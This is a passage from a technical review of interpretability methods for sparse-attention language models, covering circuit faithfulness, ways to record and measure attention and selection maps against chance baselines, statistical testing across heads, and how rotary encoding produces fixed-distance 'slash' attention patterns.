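A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), gives reason to distrust circuit size as a measure of success. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", had about 10 parts. In one circuit, a head that attends strongly to the name in the full model instead attended evenly to everything.

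Some circuits also failed on new inputs. In sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Pruning used only sentences with one man and one woman, and it often kept a shortcut, which was to choose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. On sentences with two men or two women, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

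The replication attributes the problem to the pruning, not the sparse training. Its pruning searches for any set of parts that gives a low loss, so it can find combinations that work by accident. Draye and colleagues rank heads by scoring each one separately, which leaves less room for such accidents. However, their counts of heads and edges also measure circuit size, and evaluating the circuits on inputs not used in the ranking would be a stronger test.

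### Longer inputs

Retraining used sequences of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, although the original OLMo can take 2,048. These lengths suit the short prompts of circuit research. They are far shorter than the lengths at which models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 become sparse, so anything a head does only over long distances would be missing from the maps.

Draye and colleagues ran one experiment with longer inputs, of up to 8,192 tokens, on the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They trained a dense and a sparse variant on 5 billion tokens each. The sparse variant kept about 0.4 percent of its edges and had a comparable loss. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, it scored 0.919 and 0.922, against 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense variant. Draye and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and leave inputs of 64,000 tokens or more as an open problem.

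The result is encouraging for performance but less so for readability. At 8,192 tokens, a head has about 33.6 million causal edges. The 0.4 percent that are open come to about 134,000, or 16 per query, compared with about one in OLMo. The models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But if the percentage stays about the same as inputs grow, the number of open edges grows with the square of the length, and even a model retrained to be readable soon has attention maps too large to search without a program.

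## Recording attention maps and searching them for structure

The sparse GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues leaves about 660 open edges on a short input, few enough for a person to inspect each one. For larger models and longer inputs, an investigator has to reduce each map to a few numbers and search those instead. These numbers mean little unless they are compared with the values expected by chance. The overlap expected by chance between two selection maps can range from 1 to 100 percent, depending on input length.

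### Making the recording

The input should be much longer than the selection budget, which is 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2. At the end of a 4,096-token input, the model discards half of the tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of discarded tokens at about 98.4 percent for a 128,000-token input. The first 2,048 rows of the attention map are dense regardless of input length, so statistics about selection should exclude them.

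The selection map and the weight map need separate logs. The indexer's raw scores are also worth saving because they show whether a missing token fell just below the cut or far below it. The phase of the run also matters. A model first reads its input ("prefill") and then generates tokens one at a time ("decoding"). In the quality tests of *Multi-layer Indexer*, layers copied selections from one another only during decoding, so a recording of prefill would have missed the copying.

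Neither log records how much attention the discarded tokens would have received. Researchers can estimate this by computing softmax over all earlier tokens with the head's own queries and keys, as Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) did in *LatentIndex*. Fast attention software never stores the full map, so the easiest method is to save the queries and keys during the run and compute the map afterwards. Storage stays manageable because all heads share one compressed vector per token. That vector takes 1,152 bytes in each of the DSA layers that Zan and colleagues profiled, so a model with 61 such layers needs about 9 gigabytes for an input of 131,072 tokens.

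These recomputed weights are partly hypothetical. The queries and keys come from a run in which the earlier layers used sparse attention, so they differ from those of a fully dense run. Once DeepSeek-AI had turned selection on in training, the main attention learned nothing from the tokens that the indexer dropped for a given query, so its scores for those tokens may be left over from an earlier stage of training. The recomputation must also use the running model's scaling constant, because a different constant makes every row sharper or flatter.

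The last step is to sample rows, because each head has 8.6 billion causal entries at 131,072 tokens, which is too many to store. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 7,808 heads (61 layers of 128), and the last row alone has about a billion dense weights across all of them. A workable compromise is to compute the measures on a few hundred rows spread over the whole input while the weights are in memory, and to store complete rows only for a small subset. Rows that are far apart are better for statistics, because neighbouring queries select many of the same tokens, as Qi and colleagues found. A few runs of consecutive rows are still useful for plots, since a line is hard to see in scattered rows.

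Wang and colleagues recorded attention for only one query per example, using 100 examples from each of the 13 tasks in RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. The query was always the first token of the question. At that point the model has not yet processed the rest of the question, so the recordings probably miss much of the attention used to find the answer.

### Measures for a single map

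Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention:

$$H_t=-\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,\ln\alpha_{t,i}$$

As before, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that query $t$ gives to token $i$. Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally, so $e^{H_t}$ is roughly the number of tokens in use. The row for "fell" in the first section, with weights of 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, has an entropy of about 1.02, or about 2.8 tokens out of a possible 3. The maximum entropy grows with the number of visible tokens, so only rows with similar numbers of visible tokens are comparable. In models whose rows sum to less than 1, such as DeepSeek-V4, one has to divide each row by its total before computing the entropy.

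Lai and colleagues tracked the entropy of each layer while training a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. Entropy dropped sharply within the first few hundred steps, then partly recovered and settled. Studying how a pattern arises would therefore require checkpoints from very early in training.

Two averages bring out the simplest shapes, diagonal lines and vertical lines:

$$D(\delta)=\frac{1}{|R_\delta|}\sum_{t\in R_\delta}\alpha_{t,\,t-\delta},\qquad C(i)=\frac{1}{|R^{i}|}\sum_{t\in R^{i}}\alpha_{t,i}$$

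$D(\delta)$ is the mean weight at distance $\delta$, and $R_\delta$ is the set of sampled rows that have a token that far back. A head that always reads the previous token has $D(1)$ close to 1. $C(i)$ is the mean weight in column $i$, taken over $R^i$, the sampled rows from position $i$ onwards.

Dividing by the number of rows removes only some of the advantage that early tokens have in column totals. In the six-token map, the mean for "The" is 2.43/6, or 0.41, and the mean for "cup" is 1.91/5, or 0.38. Without the first row, where "The" can attend only to itself, its mean falls to 0.29, below that of "cup". Long recordings have the same problem on a larger scale, which is another reason to leave out the early rows.

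More specialised scores each test for one known pattern. For example, the slash score detects attention at fixed distances, and the retrieval score detects heads that copy from far back in the context.

### Overlap between selections

If two layers select $k$ tokens each, the usual measure of their similarity is the share they have in common, $|A\cap B|/k$. Suppose that both layers pick at random from $n$ visible tokens. Each token in the first selection then has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the second as well, so the expected overlap is also $k/n$. For a budget of 2,048 this gives:

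| Tokens visible to the query | Shared tokens expected by chance | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 16,384 | 256 | 12.5% |
| 131,072 | 32 | 1.6% |
| 200,000 | 21 | 1.0% |

An overlap of 60 percent is unremarkable at 4,096 tokens but far above chance at 131,072, where two random selections rarely share more than 43 tokens.

The overlap of 70 to 100 percent between adjacent layers in *IndexCache* easily passes this test. Chance would give 1 percent for the last query, or about 6 percent averaged over every row, because the early rows overlap completely. Bai and colleagues measured the overlap on 768 samples of 200,000 tokens. They also found blocks of layers that overlapped heavily with one another, such as layers 17 to 30 of the model's 47, while early and late layers overlapped by at most 40 percent.

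Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Two layers that both select the most recent 1,024 tokens and fill the rest of their budget at random would share just over half of their selections, even though neither chose any token for its content. Zan and colleagues reserve part of the budget for the first tokens and a window of recent ones, and they report that quality held up with half of the budget fixed this way. Any two layers of such a model share at least half of their selected tokens by design. Bai and colleagues do not report which tokens their layers share, so some of the overlap could come from recent tokens that most layers would pick in any text.

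A better baseline compares one layer's selection in one text with the other layer's selection at the same position in an unrelated text. Whatever the two share must come from position, because the words are different. If this baseline is $b$ and the measured overlap is $o$, then $(o-b)/(1-b)$ is the overlap above the baseline as a fraction of the maximum possible. With an overlap of 80 percent and a baseline of 50 percent, this is 60 percent.

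The larger DSA models also show less overlap. *Multi-layer Indexer* measured consecutive layers with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either selection. On government reports, the index was about 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. By the formula $2J/(1+J)$, this means consecutive layers share roughly 59 and 41 percent of their token budget. The overlap hardly changed between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, although chance overlap falls from 12.5 to 1.6 percent over that range. The overlap in these models is therefore well above chance, but the figure of 70 to 100 percent comes from one model with 30 billion parameters and can't be assumed for DSA in general.

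High overlap does not make two selections interchangeable either. Bai and colleagues looked for layers that could drop their own indexer and reuse an earlier layer's selection. They first measured similarity by how little each layer's attention output changed when it used another layer's selection, then chose the arrangement with the highest total similarity. With half of the indexers removed this way, the model averaged 49.8 on three long-context benchmarks, compared with 50.7 when every second indexer was removed and 54.0 for the original model.

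They then removed indexers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal raised the prediction loss least. This kept the average at 54.0. They explain that output similarity describes each layer in isolation. A copied selection may lack a few critical tokens, which hardly changes that layer's output but causes errors that build up through later layers. They add that overlap is no better a guide, because it counts how many tokens two selections share and ignores which ones differ. In a search for patterns, too, the few tokens on which two layers disagree may matter more than the hundreds on which they agree.

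### Recall against dense attention

Recall compares the indexer's selection with the selection that the main attention would have made. Lai and colleagues define two versions for MiniMax's blocks. Let $I^*$ be the blocks that rank highest by the main attention's scores, $\hat I$ the blocks that the indexer picks, and $P_b$ the total attention weight in block $b$:

$$\text{block recall}=\frac{|I^*\cap\hat I|}{|I^*|},\qquad \text{score recall}=\frac{\sum_{b\in I^*\cap\hat I}P_b}{\sum_{b\in I^*}P_b}$$

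If the four best blocks have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and the indexer finds only the first two, block recall is 50 percent but score recall is 84 percent (0.8/0.95). Score recall was higher than block recall in the model that MiniMax converted from a dense one, so the blocks that the indexer missed mostly had low weights. The local block is always selected, which probably raises both figures.

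Wang and colleagues define attention-mass recall for single tokens and average it over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$r_h=\frac{m_h(S)}{m_h(T_h)},\qquad R_{\text{head}}=\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H}{H}$$

Here $r_h$ is the recall of head $h$, and $m_h$ of a set of tokens is the total recomputed dense weight that the head gives them. $S$ is the set of tokens the indexer selects, and $T_h$ is the same number of tokens with the highest weights in that head. The numerator includes the weight of every selected token, even those outside $T_h$. The denominator is the weight of the best possible selection, not of the whole row, so recall is not the share of all attention that the indexer keeps. If a head's best 2,048 tokens hold 80 percent of its dense weight, a recall of 90 percent means the indexer has kept 72 percent of the dense weight.

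A second version, $R_{\text{mean}}$, averages the heads' weights before computing the ratio, which can hide a head whose preferred tokens the indexer misses. For example, with two heads and a budget of one token, suppose the first head gives 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the indexer picks A, the first head has a recall of 1 and the second a recall of 0.25, so $R_{\text{head}}$ is about 0.63. Averaged over the heads, A has 0.55 and B has 0.45, so A is the best choice and $R_{\text{mean}}$ is 1. Each head's own recall is more useful for reverse-engineering than either average, because the selection map of a head with low recall is weak evidence of what that head would otherwise attend to.

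The table gives $R_{\text{head}}$ in percent for three ways of selecting tokens. In the first, each layer uses its own indexer. In *IndexCache*, four neighbouring layers all use the tokens selected by the first of those layers. In *LatentIndex*, the four layers share one compact vector per token, and each layer uses these vectors to score and select tokens for itself.

| Model | Selection | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
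|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | own indexer | 99.33 | 95.09 | 91.10 | 90.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | IndexCache | 98.86 | 92.49 | 86.68 | 85.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LatentIndex | 99.21 | 94.34 | 89.61 | 88.34 |
| GLM-5 | own indexer | 99.45 | 97.21 | 95.16 | 94.30 |
| GLM-5 | IndexCache | 99.16 | 95.78 | 92.79 | 91.55 |
| GLM-5 | LatentIndex | 99.32 | 96.65 | 94.22 | 93.12 |

The high values at 4K are the least informative, because a random selection would capture about half of the attention at that length. At 128K a random selection would capture less than 2 percent, so 90 percent is a strong result. Even so, the average head in DeepSeek-V3.2 loses a tenth of the attention that an ideal selection for that head would have kept. Layers that reused another layer's selection lost a further 6.7 points at 128K, compared with 1.8 points under *LatentIndex*. The tokens on which neighbouring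 layers differ evidently receive a good deal of attention.

It is less clear whether the model needs that attention. In *You Only Index Once* (2026), sparse models came within about 0.006 of the dense model's loss on books, scientific papers and code without recovering all of its attention mass. Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores don't follow recall closely either. At 128K, *IndexCache* lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's recall by 4.9 points but its RULER score by only 0.7. GLM-5's recall fell by only 2.8 points, but its RULER score fell by 6.6. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring recall at the first token of the question. Either way, recall can be used to check the recording but not to measure how much the model's performance suffers.

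### Subtracting the known patterns

Researchers can start looking for structure by plotting attention. BertViz (Jesse Vig, 2019) draws a head's attention as lines between words and can show all of a model's heads as a grid of thumbnails. Vig used it to find a head in GPT-2 that linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" in otherwise identical sentences. AttentionViz (Catherine Yeh and colleagues, 2023) plots a head's queries and keys from many inputs together, so that queries tend to lie near the keys they attend to. Yeh and colleagues used it to find heads in an image model that group parts of a picture by hue or by brightness. Both tools are useful for studying individual heads, but neither is practical for thousands of heads on inputs of 100,000 tokens. People also tend to notice the strongest pattern in a plot, which is usually already known.

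It therefore helps to remove the known patterns first. A simple model treats each weight as the product of a factor for its row, a factor for its distance and a factor for its column, which becomes a sum after taking logarithms:

$$\ln\alpha_{t,i}=a_t+f(t-i)+g(i)+r_{t,i}$$

The term $a_t$ absorbs the softmax denominator of the row, $f$ describes attention to fixed distances, and $g$ describes tokens that attract attention from all positions, such as the first token. The residual $r_{t,i}$ is what remains. If the weight from "it" to "cup" is four times the weight expected from distance and column, the residual is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The fit should use the recomputed dense weights, since the logarithm of an exact zero is undefined. It should also give little influence to the many near-zero weights, for example by fitting the product form directly to the weights with Poisson regression.

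Lai and colleagues published maps of how often the indexer selected each block for four groups of heads in an early layer and four in a later one. All the groups selected nearby blocks and the first block, and these are the most visible features of the maps. Selecting nearby blocks is partly compulsory, and attention to the start of a text is well known. The faint stripes further back still need an explanation. Each group had a different set of stripes, and they were fewer and sharper in the later layer.

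### Grouping heads by what remains

Heads with large residuals may have new kinds of attention pattern, and clustering sorts these heads into types. However, cell (500, 20) corresponds to a different pair of words in each text, so averaging residual maps over texts erases any pattern tied to content. One can instead average the residuals over kinds of token pair, such as identical tokens, tokens in the same sentence or matching brackets, but this only finds patterns that fit the chosen kinds. Another option is to train a network to learn how to describe a map.

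Early versions of both ideas come from models other than today's language models. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) clustered the heads of BERT, a language model in which tokens can attend in both directions, by the distances they attend to, and distinguished dense, vertical and diagonal maps. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) applied t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in a plane, to the attention maps of an image model. t-SNE did not separate similar maps from dissimilar ones until the maps had been processed by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it. t-SNE can also produce clusters from data that has none, so clear groups in a t-SNE plot still need to be checked on other maps.

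Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) report the largest search of this kind in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They treated each attention map as a grayscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, hid half of its patches and trained a network to fill them in. To do this well, the network has to learn which shapes tend to occur together. They trained it on 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, in under 100 hours of processor time. The network had to use the logarithm of the attention weights, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and the reconstructions were corrupted without this step.

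Using code as input addresses the problem of averaging over texts, because a parser can find thousands of comparable places in Java programs, such as a missing closing bracket or a missing number. Maps from different files then show the model doing the same kind of task. Katzy and colleagues also fed the models noise, which is an easy control to add to any search, since a pattern that also appears on noise is unlikely to depend on the text's content.

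The attention maps contained shapes that recurred across many inputs. A network trained on the maps of one size of StarCoder2 also reconstructed those of the other sizes with only a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests that the models share many attention patterns. A classifier given only the maps predicted with 55 to 70 percent accuracy, depending on the task, whether the model's next token would be correct. Switching off selected heads raised the model's accuracy by up to 13.6 percent, but accuracy collapsed when too many were switched off.

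The maps therefore contain some information about behaviour, but the classifier may only have learned to recognise difficult inputs. That would not show that the patterns are part of a mechanism.

This method would need changes to work on sparse models. At 256 tokens, a model with a budget of 2,048 discards nothing, and a map of 131,072 tokens has about 262,000 times as many cells as one of 256. The logarithm is also undefined for tokens that the indexer dropped, so the selection map would have to be supplied as a second image. Katzy and colleagues suggest using the network, which was trained only on maps from correct predictions, to detect anomalies, and this use could carry over directly. An investigator could first inspect the maps that the network reconstructs badly, since they are unlike those it was trained on.

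### Confirming a pattern and correcting for the number of heads

Inspecting an outlier should produce a rule that a program can apply. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) calls a pattern interpretable only if one can write it as a yes-or-no condition on a pair of tokens, such as "the second token is the same word as the first". It ranks heads by their importance to a task, inspects the top few in each layer, and keeps patterns that occur consistently and help with the task. Starting with important heads saves effort but misses heads that matter only for other tasks.

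The rule should then be tested on texts that were not used to find it. The split should be by document, since neighbouring rows of one text's attention map are nearly identical, and the new texts should include a different genre. If a head is thought to attend to the latest section heading, the test should compare the weight it gives to headings in new documents with the weight it gives to other tokens at similar distances.

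With 7,808 heads and the usual significance level of 5 percent, about 390 heads would pass a test by chance even if none had any real structure, so the level needs correcting. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000064 per head. Testing 20 measures on every head means dividing by 20 again. Claims about which tokens DeepSeek-V3.2 selects, rather than how it weights them, involve only 61 maps, because all the heads in a layer share one.

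Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when heads resemble one another. A permutation test can take the resemblance into account:

1. For each head and document, compute how far the measure lies above or below its baseline.
2. For each document, flip a coin, and on tails reverse the sign of this difference for all heads at once.
3. Average over documents, divide by the standard error, and note the largest value that any head reaches.
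4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and accept only heads whose real value exceeds 95 percent of these maxima.

The coin toss treats differences above and below the baseline as equally likely, as we would expect if there were no pattern. Reversing the differences for all attention heads together preserves the similarity between heads. The test counts documents, not rows, as independent observations, so a recording of 50 documents is more useful than one of 5 documents with ten times as many rows.

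Using held-out texts is simpler. An investigator can search one set of documents freely, choose ten heads, and test only those ten on the held-out set at a level of 0.5 percent each. With many documents, even a trivial deviation can pass such a test, so the investigator also has to report the size of the effect. A head that gives section headings 1.02 times the expected weight is probably not a heading detector, even if its p-value is very small.

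## Attention at fixed distances

Some heads attend to the token a fixed number of places back, regardless of the text. In an attention map this produces a line parallel to the diagonal, which researchers call a slash. Its cause is better understood than that of most patterns, because rotary encoding makes attention scores depend directly on distance. This explanation is strong for distances of a few tokens and much weaker for distances of a thousand. The stripes in MiniMax's selection maps, which the previous section left unexplained, are at the longer distances, where the explanation is weaker.

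### Rows, columns and slashes

Rewon Child and colleagues found this kind of attention in images in 2019. They trained a 128-layer dense transformer to predict small colour pictures one value at a time, and plotted where it attended. Many early layers attended to nearby values, while two later layers split their attention between the rows and columns of the picture. The researchers built both patterns into the fixed mask of the Sparse Transformer.

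Reading up a column means attending at fixed distances. The pictures were 32 pixels wide with three colour values per pixel, so each row took up 96 tokens. The same colour value one row up is always 96 tokens back, and two rows up is 192 back. Child and colleagues expected regular intervals to suit text less well, since text has no fixed row length, and they designed a different mask for it.

Huiqiang Jiang and colleagues (2024) still found slashes in language models when they sorted the heads of several models into three shapes for *MInference*, a method that speeds up the processing of long inputs. A-shaped heads attend to the first tokens and a window of recent ones. Vertical-slash heads attend to particular columns and particular distances, and block-sparse heads attend to scattered blocks. *MInference* assigns each head a shape in advance but determines the exact columns and distances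 for each input. This leaves open how much a slash depends on the head and how much on the text.

### Measuring a slash

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, took up this question with three dense models from 2024: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They define the average slash score of a head at distance $\Delta$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N}S_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right]$$

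Here $S_{i,i-\Delta}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the token $\Delta$ places back, $N$ is the length of the prompt $P$, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over prompts. The score is $D(\Delta)$ from the previous section, averaged over prompts. In the six-token map of the first section, the weights at distance 1 are 0.60, 0.49, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.30, so the score is 0.36. This is only 0.07 higher than the 0.29 that a head attending equally to every visible token would score on a map this small.

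Cheng and colleagues used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and counted a head as slash-dominant if it scored at least 0.1 at some distance. They excluded entries involving positions 1 to 4 because the earliest tokens attract heavy attention for other reasons. At this length, uniform attention scores about 0.0012 at distance 1, so the threshold is about 80 times that. All three models had heads that met it, at distances from 0 to 4. At distance 0 a token attends to itself, and a head at distance 1 can do the first step of the induction mechanism, which a later section covers.

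### The same heads on random tokens

To test whether the slashes depend on the text, Cheng and colleagues ran the same heads on 500 prompts, each made of 6,000 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The slashes stayed at the same distances. Most heads kept more than half of their original score, and scores were generally as high as on real text or higher. An increase would make sense if relevant tokens in real text draw some attention away from the slash.

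The slash is a property of the trained head, and the architecture only makes it possible. Cheng and colleagues conclude from a test on random tokens that slash dominance is intrinsic to the architecture. However, random tokens remove the input's meaning but leave the trained weights in place, and heads with identical architecture have slashes at different distances or none at all.

### Nearly identical queries and keys

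A head's scores depend on its queries, its keys and the rotation. Cheng and colleagues looked first at the queries and keys as they are before the rotation. They stacked the queries of all tokens in a prompt into a table, with one row per token, and computed

$$r_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. If $r_1$ is 1, all the queries lie along a single line. They did the same for the keys. In each model's slash heads, the average $r_1$ was above 0.9 for the queries or the keys, or both, and it was lower across all heads. The lengths of the vectors also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 percent of the mean.

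This is surprising, because the vectors from which a head computes its queries and keys differ a lot between tokens. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the first layer. Qwen adds a learned bias vector to every query and key, and this bias can be much longer than the part that depends on the token. If it is ten times as long, the sum always points within about 6 degrees of the bias. Gemma and Llama have no such bias, but their token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, all at a similar angle to one axis, and a slash head's query and key matrices respond mostly to the component along that axis. In later layers the queries and keys are also similar across tokens, but the cause is less clear.

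### Why the score depends only on distance

RoPE divides a query into pairs of components and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates pair $\ell$ by the token's position times a fixed frequency $\theta_\ell$, and it does the same to the key. Suppose the query's arrow has length $a_\ell$ and angle $\alpha_\ell$, and the key's arrow has length $b_\ell$ and angle $\beta_\ell$. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the rotation changes the angles to $\alpha_\ell+i\theta_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell+j\theta_\ell$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up the pairs gives the score, apart from the usual scaling:

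$$s(i,j)=\sum_{\ell}A_\ell\cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j)+\varphi_\ell\big),\qquad A_\ell=a_\ell b_\ell,\quad \varphi_\ell=\alpha_\ell-\beta_\ell$$

This formula holds for any head with RoPE. Normally $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ change from one pair of tokens to the next, which is how content affects the score. If the queries are all nearly the same, and so are the keys, then $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ are nearly constant and the score depends almost entirely on the distance $i-j$. Every row of the map then peaks at the same distance. The argument depends on both conditions, because with identical keys but varied queries, each row could peak at a different distance.

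For example, three pairs could have amplitude 1, periods of 3, 4 and 5 tokens, and phases that make each cosine peak at distance 2.

| Distance | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −2.31 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −2.31 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
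| 6 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The pair with period 4 peaks at distance 2 but also at 6, 10, 14 and so on, so by itself it would produce evenly spaced lines in the attention pattern. The three pairs all peak at distance 2, and together they largely cancel at the other short distances. If the amplitudes are 2 instead of 1, a query with ten tokens before it puts 97 percent of its attention on the token two places back.

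However, the three cosines peak together again at distance 62, because 60 is a multiple of 3, 4 and 5. They also come close at distance 26. A query with 100 tokens before it would attend equally to the tokens 2 and 62 places back, although the task did not require the longer distance.

Real heads have many more pairs, with periods from about 6 tokens to millions in some models. A pair with a very long period cannot produce a line one token wide, because its cosine hardly changes between neighbouring distances. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving six pairs at a time unrotated. The slash score dropped most when the six pairs had high frequencies (short periods), somewhat less for medium frequencies, and least for low ones.

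### What the theorem assumes and proves

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a slash, though in a much simpler model than the ones they measured. It has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt alternates inputs and labels and ends with an input whose label the model has to predict. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, and every prompt has a new function. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

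- Every embedding consists of a component that all tokens share and a content component in separate coordinates, which puts the embeddings on a cone.
- The cosines for the shared component, added with equal weights, form a pulse. Their sum is high at distance 0 and almost flat at every other distance up to the length of the prompt.
- The frequencies for the content component are so low that it barely rotates within a prompt.
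- The prompt is very long compared with the number of distinct inputs.

Training adjusts one block of query weights in the first layer and then one in the second, while the other weights stay fixed. Gradient descent makes the first layer put nearly all of its attention on the previous token, and the remainder shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the prompt length $N$ grows. The second layer then learns to attend to labels whose inputs match the final input, and the prediction error becomes small. The number of training steps grows only polynomially.

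This proves that the conditions are sufficient in the simplified model. The result depends heavily on the simplification, which fixes the first layer's query and key weights for content at zero, so that its attention can depend only on distance. The pulse assumption has some support from real models, since Cheng and colleagues added up the cosines of the most active frequencies in their three models and found a similar peak. The slash is at distance 1 because each label in the data directly follows its input. Cheng and colleagues note that if the label came $\Delta$ places after the input, the same reasoning would give a slash at distance $\Delta$.

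Training data can also explain why different heads attend at different distances. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on artificial sequences. Each next token depended on the previous 12 tokens, which were divided into three groups of four with unequal influence. At first all three heads attended to the most influential group. Then one head switched to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. In a simplified version of the model, heads that started out identical never diverged. With too little training data, the model never learned to use the less influential groups. In this toy setting, the distances at which a head attended depended on which earlier tokens helped prediction and on where the other heads already attended.

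### Slashes a thousand tokens back

In Qwen, Cheng and colleagues also found slashes at distances such as 804, 937 and 1,934. Their scores are of the order of 0.001, a hundredth of the threshold for short distances, and at that level the comparison with uniform attention matters a great deal. A head that attends equally to everything gives each token a weight of $1/t$ in row $t$. At distance 1,000 in a 6,000-token input, its average slash score is

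$$\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{t=1001}^{6000}\frac{1}{t}\approx\frac{\ln 6}{5000}\approx 0.00036$$

A score of 0.001 is therefore less than three times the uniform score, which is what a head with no preference would get. The same threshold is 2.2 times the uniform score at distance 500 and 5.5 times at distance 5,000, so it is stricter for longer distances. A slash with a score of 0.001 carries only a thousandth of the head's attention.

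Uniform attention is not an ideal baseline either. Many heads give most of their attention to the first tokens and to nearby ones, leaving so little for the rest of the text that 0.001 at one distance could be a clear peak. Comparing a distance with its neighbours in the same head would be more informative. A true slash at 937 should stand out from 930 and 944, while a head that spreads its attention widely would score about the same at all three. With a fixed threshold of 0.001, Cheng and colleagues found that almost every head counted as slash-dominant for distances below 10, because nearby words are relevant in ordinary language, so they restricted the search to distances from 500 to 5,000. They leave a better definition to future work.

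The distant slashes passed most of the same checks. They persisted on random tokens, and their queries or keys again lay close to a single line. This is good evidence that they come from the head and its rotary encoding, but it does not show that they are useful to the model.

In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these lines are by-products, like the peak at distance 62 in the example above, and call them "ghost" sub-diagonals. One head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B attends mainly to the previous token, but its attention map, averaged over 100 book passages of 4,096 tokens, has many other lines further back. Du and colleagues prove that such repeats are unavoidable with identical queries and identical keys. For any tolerance above zero, infinitely many distances have a score within that tolerance of the maximum. The theorem doesn't limit how far away the first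 repeat can be, and with many active frequencies it could lie beyond the longest input that a model accepts. The theorem is therefore compatible with the pulse assumption of Cheng and colleagues, which covers only distances within the prompt.

Du and colleagues address this by ignoring each pair once the distance exceeds its period. In the example with three pairs, this leaves the score at distance 2 unchanged and reduces the one at distance 62 to zero. In the Qwen3-8B head, the extra lines disappeared and the one at distance 1 remained. The researchers applied the change to five trained models without retraining them and measured performance on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, with inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved from 35.7 to 40.0, and three other models improved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Llama3.1-8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2.

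At least four models can evidently work without rotations beyond the first period, and so without any slash that depends on them. It is harder to tell whether the ghost lines had been hurting their performance, because the change affects the scores of every head at once. The loss in Llama3.1-8B could mean that this model relied on something the method removed. Its close relative Llama3-8B is one of the two models in which Cheng and colleagues found distant slashes, so it would be a good place to look for a useful one. Another random-token test would not help, because a useful slash and a ghost would both still appear.

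### The stripes in MiniMax's selection maps

Lai and colleagues describe the stripes in their maps as long-range relative positions, which would make them slashes. They see the differences between groups of heads as a sign that the indexer has learned patterns specific to each group. They do not explain why it tends to select these distances or report which inputs they averaged to make the maps.

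These maps are much coarser than the ones Cheng and colleagues used. Each cell covers a block of 128 queries and a block of 128 keys, so a stripe ten blocks from the diagonal covers every distance from 1,153 to 1,407. Blocks are also selected by chance at a substantial rate. If the 15 free places in a query's budget were filled at random, a query at the end of a 32,768-token input would select any given earlier block about 6 percent of the time, and the rate is higher for earlier queries.

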